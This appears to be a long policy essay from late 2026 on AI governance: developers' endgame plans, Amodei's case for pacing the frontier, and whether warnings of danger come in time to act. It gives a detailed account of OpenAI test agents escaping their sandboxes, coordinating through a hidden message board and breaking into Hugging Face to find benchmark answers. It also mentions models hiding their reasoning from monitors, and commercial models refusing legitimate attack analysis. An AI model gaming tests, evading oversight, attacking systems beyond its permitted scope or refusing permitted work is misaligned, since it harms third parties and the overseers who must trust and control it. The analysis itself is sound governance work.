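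Google DeepMind's technical report by Shah and colleagues comes closest to meeting the index's criteria. It proposes two lines of defence against a misaligned model, one in how developers train it and another in the security around it. But it is a research agenda from a safety team, and it leaves out governance. Saying that the companies have no plans is an exaggeration, because they have research programmes and rules for the next few models. But as of June, they had not published an account of how these would lead to lasting control of systems far more capable than people.

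### Whether there are plans nobody has seen

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor strategy. Z.ai said it had not published its internal plan because the field was moving quickly and the solutions were uncertain. Anthropic, asked the same question, linked to its compliance framework, which covers sabotage and loss of control. A company may also have good reason for secrecy, since a full description of its monitoring could help a thief or a model evade it.

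Still, there is some evidence that the developers have no complete secret plan. In its own policy, Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and acknowledges that systems skilled at deception could undermine that work. If Anthropic or OpenAI had a convincing plan, it would presumably have shown it to the many employees who, as Mills reported, doubt that anyone can safely release its strongest models. Even a good secret plan would be of limited use, because governments could not check it or prepare for their part in it.

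Companies may have published more since June. Anthropic paused general releases almost six months after the evidence cutoff, but the pause doesn't show how anyone would control a much stronger model.

### Why smooth progress might still end badly

The argument that an endgame is necessary appears in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a post on the forum LessWrong. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The author grants much of what an optimist would hope for:

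- The first superintelligent systems are moderately likely to be somewhat kind to people.
- Experiments on nearly human-level AI teach developers a fair amount about slightly stronger systems.
- People gain better control over superhuman AI, and use it to build defences that catch any system attempting explosive self-improvement.

The author also assumes that a global halt is politically impossible and that nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AI systems dominate the solar system.

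The danger then comes from competition, in an argument modelled on the economist Robin Hanson's work. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. Some will be "grabby", meaning they take as many resources as they can, and their copies will tend to be grabby too. If no authority is strong enough to stop them, they grow faster than every group that spends resources on anything else, such as human welfare. This does people little harm while unused matter and energy are plentiful. When those run out, people survive only if much stronger parties keep choosing to leave them alone.

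How long grabby systems would take to catch up depends heavily on the size of their advantage. Suppose they start with a millionth of the resources that everyone else has. If their holdings relative to everyone else's doubled each year, they would draw level in about 20 years. If that ratio grew by only 1 per cent a year, it would take almost 1,400 years.

The author expects it to be quick, because digital minds could go through hundreds or thousands of years of development in one calendar year. The author guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and thinks 80 is very unrealistic. Others might have to change so much that they were no longer recognisably human. The author is moderately confident in this view but admits a great deal of uncertainty.

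If this is right, competition would push the risk up, since each year more resources would belong to systems that cared less about people. That would counter the defence that muddling through can work as long as each year's corrections keep lowering the risk.

The argument has gaps, some of which the author concedes. Superintelligent systems might foresee the problem and agree to prevent it. The author thinks they probably could, but only if they acted while those who still cared about people held most of the power. One commenter added that if a region of space can be defended against any attacker, people could survive losing the competition for the rest of the universe.

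The post also has a narrower target than its title suggests. It explicitly excludes people who hope to use AI to solve alignment, a group that includes Karnofsky and, to a large extent, the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject its starting point, because they don't expect superintelligence of this kind. The argument works best against someone who expects a decentralised world to carry on much as before, only faster. Even then, it doesn't show that a smooth takeoff is worse than an abrupt one. An older forum post, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, concluded that slow progress was more likely to end well overall, though not clearly safer in every respect.

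### The reply from the "muddle through" camp

The author wrote that every way of avoiding a bad future seemed to need some "pretty godlike" process to limit competition. A reader replied that no plausible account of a good future included such a process either, and joined the "muddle through" camp for that reason.

The reader asked what someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have done. That person might have foreseen engines in mills and ships, but not electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet. A detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed, and would probably have done more harm the more drastic its local successes were. The reader also feared that a plan for AI would start concentrating power now in the hands of people who seemed cruel and unenlightened. The reader did not claim that muddling through was likely to work, only that there seemed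 to be no alternative.

The author agreed with much of this, and named communism as one failed attempt to steer the industrial revolution. But the author thought that people could still reason ahead a little, since anyone who saw the first steam train and didn't realise that everything was about to change would have been badly unprepared. The author also conceded having no plan for long-term safeguards beyond "some kind of muddling through". The remaining disagreement was about whether the safeguards have to be permanent, whether they require a great deal of wisdom, and whether someone must build them before insufficiently friendly AI controls the solar system.

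The critics' argument succeeds only if the grabby systems have a lasting advantage that defenders can't cancel and any agreement to restrain them comes too late. The post makes both seem possible but doesn't show that either is likely. A deadline for building safeguards also doesn't prove that anyone must design them today, because people might design them better in a few years, with more knowledge and more capable tools.

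A defender of muddling through has to show that waiting is safe, which means that today's small steps leave the later choice open and that someone will recognise when to make it. The steam engine is a poor guide because industrialisation took generations, which gave people time to pass factory laws and clean up rivers after seeing the damage. The fear of concentrated power is a better argument for muddling through, but it counts mainly against plans that put one authority in charge of everything.

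### Whether the critics have an endgame

The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who recommends a policy should write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, because doing so exposes difficulties that are easy to miss in an abstract proposal. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and applied it to its own Plan A, a negotiated slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. It asked critics to compare the result with existing plans, not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy".

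Plan A does well on that test. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, links to rival proposals from OpenAI, Amodei and the White House, among others, and says that nobody has publicly worked through any of them in nearly as much depth. He also calls some of them promising, so even one of the main critics accepts that others have plans.

Plan A looks weaker by the index's standard, which requires a likely solution to alignment. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, presented it as a way to gain roughly a decade to find such a solution. People would eventually hand much of the work to AI systems with good philosophical judgement. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one of the authors said that such judgement might not arise by default, and wished the team had "written (and thought) about this more carefully". The AI Futures Project itself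 calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of".

Other critics mainly want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for now. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that building it with anything like current methods would be expected to cause human extinction, and proposes a "sufficiently aggressive policy response". Although these critics don't need a plan for controlling superintelligence, they do need to explain how a halt would be maintained and what would end it.

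Defenders of muddling through don't have a plan either. Karnofsky tried to describe success from beginning to end in *Success without dignity*, but granted that many readers would find his account "vague, wishful and wildly unrealistic".

Nobody in this dispute has a complete endgame, but the lack of one is a bigger problem for the developers because they are building the systems in the meantime. The 1712 argument fairly excuses them from describing the world of 2100, but not from stating clearly when they would halt, which is the most practical requirement in the index. A company can say what evidence would make it stop, who would decide and what would allow it to resume without predicting the distant future. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each supported the option of a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they made it conditional on rivals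 stopping too, and none had defined what would trigger or end it.

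## The case for slowing the frontier so that correction can keep up

During 2026 some leaders of the frontier companies began to argue for "pacing", their term for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. They still favored releasing models, watching them and correcting faults, but argued that this works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for people to fix the faults in one generation of models before the next arrives. The main advocate of pacing is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote three essays on AI policy between June and November and changed his mind after the first.

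### From testing to a slower pace

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory tests but not for a limit on the speed of AI development. He attributed Anthropic's earlier caution about regulation partly to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take, so detailed laws might well have missed them. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws, which would help governments see what was coming and keep their options open. Winter and Bullock's radical optionality is based on much the same reasoning.

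By June, Amodei thought that stage was over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a real danger to computer security, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. He wanted rules like those the US Federal Aviation Administration sets for aircraft safety. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei thought AI might later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

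A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

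In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He was convinced partly because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own failure. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This was a correction in Lindblom's sense, because Amodei revised his advice within three months after seeing where the existing pace had led.

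He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought that if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels, they could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to slow down late rather than early, but a late slowdown would come when each new model is worth the most to customers and rival states.

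Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could verify the company's promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with narrow bans on uses such as making biological weapons.

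### The September endorsements

Amodei published at 10 a.m. in New York, and the other leading companies responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

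Of the three, only Altman made a promise. In the post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he added that his company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

The companies were under pressure by then. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. Members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set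 by others. Amodei did not cite the resignation as a reason, and the timing doesn't make his argument wrong. But endorsements made under such pressure are weak evidence of what the companies will do once it eases.

### What binds Anthropic now

In the second part of the essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible federal law and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. In September he had suggested that governments might agree internationally on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement, and he now proposed a way to set one. No one could use a significantly stronger model to improve future models until 60 to 90 days had passed. He wanted to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors, which build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding. He did not object to companies using AI in small ways to improve AI, as they have for years.

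| Measure | What Anthropic does on its own | What waits for law or for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Gives METR staff employee-like access | The same duty for every frontier company |
| Waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Safety before further training | Delayed the next model's first training stage by at least six weeks | Government power to block training or use when safety lags behind capability |
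| Tests and risk assessments | Publishes Risk Reports under its own policy | Mandatory assessments, and tests by the government or licensed outsiders |
| Common limits on speed | None | Agreement among companies in democracies, then with other governments |

Anthropic can withdraw any commitment in the middle column, as it withdrew its pause pledge in February. The new commitments are also weaker than that pledge, since the only ones that slow development are a two-week wait and a delay whose length the company decides.

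### Whose interests pacing serves

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules for their own benefit. He and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up.

Anthropic has since met part of that challenge. A company seeking protection would probably want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and limited its liability. In November Amodei instead argued that federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points, although he criticised much of the rest. But the bill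 that Anthropic had circulated shortly before would have overridden some state laws. Mandatory tests could also burden a new competitor more than an established company, so Sacks's charge has some merit, though less than he suggested.

A related objection is that antitrust law may prevent companies from setting a common pace among themselves. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look much like that. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman was right that a company can improve its own safety without an exemption, but that doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on a pace. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. If a government set the limit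 by law, the companies would not need a private agreement.

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects to Amodei's role more generally. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In his introductory note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do.

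Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei partly concedes the point about authority in his November proposals, since he wants the law to require evaluators and to let the government block dangerous models. Until such a law is in place, METR's main power is to publish what it finds.

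### Whether a year or two is enough

The AI Futures Project objects instead that Amodei wants too little. The day after the second essay, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called it a step in the right direction and supported mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. But he thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concluded that an international agreement is probably necessary.

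Amodei's figures partly support this. In September he wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown among democracies alone could therefore gain about a year at most, which is the bottom of the range he hoped for. To gain more time, they would have to lengthen their lead, for instance through tighter chip controls, or reach an agreement with China.

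The AI Futures Project prefers an agreement between the United States and China. Under its Plan A, the two countries delay superintelligence, which it thinks would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* explains that everything depends on a joint regulatory system with China. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and what the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction" deters cheating. Lifland would have American developers pause research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that they are serious. Plan B applies only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Lifland would also accept the stricter agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose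 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely.

Amodei considers a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, does not want to give up AI's benefits, and believes that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz has questioned whether good operations would be enough, but accepts that they mostly are for today's models. A year's delay might make a large difference if Amodei is right about how hard the safety problem is, but would mostly postpone the same danger if Lifland is right.

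Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could measure computing power, but whether a model is safe enough is a matter of judgement, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable at present. The weakness of a cap is that researchers may find ways to make more progress with the same computing power.

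### What the companies had delivered by December

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can still demand that METR remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

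That right mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had most informed them. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern for anyone who wants a slower race. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR has at least shown that it will contradict the company, as it did over whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

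OpenAI made a matching promise but set no date. The White House has since given the companies that signed its accord until 31 December to make arrangements with outside evaluators.

Anthropic also slowed some of its training by moving the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage, from November to January to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent that day.

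Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as a normal pause between models. The same commenter wrote that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount this autumn, though because of safety problems.

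Lifland estimated what these measures would achieve if AI research keeps accelerating. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because most research would continue while one training run waits. He thought his model slightly underestimated this effect. A 14-day waiting period would do more because it would apply to each new model. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

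A waiting period delays research by less than its full length because researchers keep working with the previous model. If a new model would make research 50 per cent faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take a little over nine days with the new one, so a 14-day wait would set researchers back by less than five days. The delay grows as models contribute more to research, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow development.

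Releases did not slow at first. On 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the research group Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Epoch AI judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, to be about equal. Anthropic did not pause general releases until 30 November, Eadicicco reported.

### Triggers, limits and an end point

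A new strategy should differ from muddling through in more than speed. It should specify which events trigger action, what limits then apply, and what outcome it aims for.

Amodei names some triggers. A model that "advances the frontier" starts the 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and reaching a capability threshold would give the government power to block. The most important trigger is much vaguer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade it. In January the company will also decide for itself whether its next model may proceed.

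The limits are clearer, since the waiting periods are given in numbers and the lead over China sets a rough maximum for any slowdown among democracies. Amodei wants safety work to keep up, but he doesn't say how anyone would know that it had caught up, or when the speed limits could end. The AI Futures Project says that development of existentially dangerous AI should wait until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Its date of 2040 comes from a scenario, though, and nobody can be sure that ten more years would be enough.

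Pacing is therefore best described as muddling through with more of its assumptions stated. Amodei says that correction needs time, that the current pace may not leave enough of it, and that no company can supply it alone. He says much less about which mistakes people could still undo. Unlike Lindblom, who could assume that the world changed slowly, he treats the speed of AI development as something for policy to set. So far Anthropic has set only its own speed, and by Lifland's estimates its measures would gain weeks, not the year or two that Amodei wants.

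## Whether warnings come early enough to act on

The case for pacing assumes that, at the present speed, warnings of danger leave too little time to respond. People can partly check this. Before the warning time runs out, somebody has to notice the first sign of a danger, the people in charge have to agree on a response, and they have to carry it out. Incremental adjustment can therefore prevent a harm only if:

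warning time > time to notice + time to agree + time to act

The time needed to respond depends mostly on institutions, which speed up slowly if at all, while warning time depends on how fast AI progresses. Suppose the first sign of a danger appears at one level of AI ability, and the danger becomes serious a fixed distance above that level. Warning time is then that distance divided by the speed of progress. If AI progresses twice as fast, warning time halves, but a legislature still takes just as long to pass a law.

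### How far AI moves while a law takes effect

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). On 20 November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

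Illinois signed its audit law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, about 18 months later. If the trend holds, the length of tasks that models can complete will double five times in that period, making it 32 times as long at the first audits as when the governor signed the law. The table applies the same calculation to other delays.

| Delay | Length | Rise in time horizon on METR's trend |
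|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports in California | 15 days | About 10 per cent |
| Time to write the main rules under the FRONTIER bill | 180 days | About 3-fold |
| Signing of the Illinois law to the first audits | About 18 months | 32-fold |
| Three years, a little less than the EU's AI Act took from proposal to entry into force | 36 months | About 1,000-fold |

A time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, in the hours a skilled person would need. It doesn't measure how dangerous the model is or how long it can work alone. A short hacking task may do more harm than a long bookkeeping task, so a 32-fold rise in time horizons could bring several new dangers or none. The trend may also slow down. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, they would rise only sixfold in the same 18 months.

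The calculation shows how different the audited systems could be from those the legislators had in mind. This difference matters less for an audit than for a detailed technical rule, because auditors can use the tests current at the time. It is more serious if the danger appears before the audits begin.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which take actions on a computer without a person approving each one. It kept them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. It also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

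One of the tests, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They found a way out of their sandboxes through Artifactory, a service that supplied the sandboxes with software, and used it as a message board to share what they had learned. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the board during the incident.

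The first signs appeared two months before the break-in became public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first note on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI says in its technical report that responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

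On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control. It closed the holes it knew about and restarted its tests on 7 July. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. A day later the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

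The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions to that day. Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts, but nobody connected them quickly enough to stop the attack that weekend. The agents ran code on dozens of servers, took credentials and copied some private data. They gained nothing by it, because many already had the correct answer to their task and were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

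Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it told the public that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but that it did not know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs after another alert, this time about agents attacking its internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found among the agents' files. It learned that it was probably responsible for the attack because Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

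| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees the message board (about 26 May) | Agents enter Hugging Face (11 July) | About 46 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue (27 June) | Agents enter Hugging Face | 14 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July) | Agents enter Hugging Face | 6 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts them off (13 July) | 2 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents (20 July) | 9 days |
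| Hugging Face tells the public (16 July) | OpenAI tells the public (21 July) | 5 days |
| OpenAI team sees the message board | OpenAI publishes its full report (26 August) | About 92 days |

OpenAI had about 46 days of warning. That was enough time to act, since the company stopped the active runs within about a day once it took the 19 July alert seriously. It missed the warning because what its staff saw in May and June never reached anyone who both understood it and was ready to stop the test. OpenAI could have stopped the test without a rival's consent or a new law.

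The warnings were harder to recognize at the time than they seem in hindsight. The agents' task was to hack things, so an alert about hacking was easy to read as a sign that the test was working as intended. That excuse is weaker for the May observation, because nobody had asked the agents to write to one another. It is weaker still after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a shared service but let the tests resume two days later.

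### What the warning led to

Once OpenAI began to respond, it acted fast and took costly steps that went well beyond fixing the holes. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It also paused a stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

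OpenAI also shortened its response time for future incidents. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests of this kind. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would leave ample time for a half-hour response. But this estimate is for a failure OpenAI already knows about. A model that hid its reasoning, as some of Mills's sources say the newest ones have, might give less warning or none.

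Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. When its staff had asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work because the material looked like hacking, which caused a delay that nobody had planned for. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

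Public bodies took longer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, published a brief on the incident on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The White House accord, with its clause on models that hack other systems, came eight days later. Its first deadline is 31 December, 163 days after the disclosure. If METR's trend holds, time horizons will nearly triple over those 163 days. By early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. Congress has not passed a law in response to the incident. The break-in also helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace.

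### A warning of what?

Some of the time needed to reach agreement is spent deciding what a warning means. For example, OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as the work of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson of the incident is that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices. The panel's more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It doesn't predict that people will lose control, but it warns that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee control over more capable agents.

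In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats the breach mainly as a fault in the model when it should have looked harder at the company's oversight. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that talk of "rogue" agents can hamper the investigations. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the agent cheated to do what OpenAI had asked rather than running amok.

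The critics have good evidence. When OpenAI later reran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, which it already had but did not use the first time, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. But some agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company, probably without authorisation, and carried on. One held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. A stricter network rule might have contained all the agents, but it would not have changed their behaviour.

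The two diagnoses imply different deadlines. A company can extend its existing safeguards to its internal tests within weeks. But if the fault comes from training, developers have to correct it before agents become able to bypass the safeguards, and nobody knows when that will be.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A capability threshold is meant to provide a warning without an accident having to happen first. Anthropic's threshold for automated research became the most important test of this in 2026, because faster research leaves less time to act on every other warning.

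In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the company's evidence was not public.

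On 5 November METR published its own estimate, using Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The restriction to well-specified tasks is important because much research consists of working out what the task should be. Still, if dangerous abilities also improved twice as fast, a danger that was a year away at the old pace would be six months away.

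Anthropic's securities filing followed five days later. The company relied on its forecasts and overall pace, not on observations of current models, when it said it had met the threshold. A threshold that a company can meet on a forecast gives better warning than one that requires proof, because collecting the proof uses up the time available to act.

Anthropic's response was modest but quick. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige the company to stop, but twenty days after the filing Amodei announced the later start to training and the pause in general releases. That was almost seven months after METR had objected to the company's reasoning. Not all of that time counts as delay, because METR had not said in May that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But an outsider had identified the weak point in the argument half a year before the acceleration was measured, and Anthropic did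 not slow down in between.

METR concluded that AI research had sped up, but because of Anthropic's redactions, lawmakers did not see most of the evidence behind that conclusion. They would need that evidence to judge how much time they had left to write rules, so their warning was much less useful than the one Anthropic and METR had.

### How usable the warnings are

A defender of muddling through can argue that the break-in showed people something was wrong without a catastrophe. It was serious but did limited damage, and Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that many people called it a "warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also used. Within six weeks both companies had published detailed accounts, and METR and Redwood Research had published an independent investigation. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic. Lawmakers and regulators in several places started asking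 questions, which few of them were doing in 2023.

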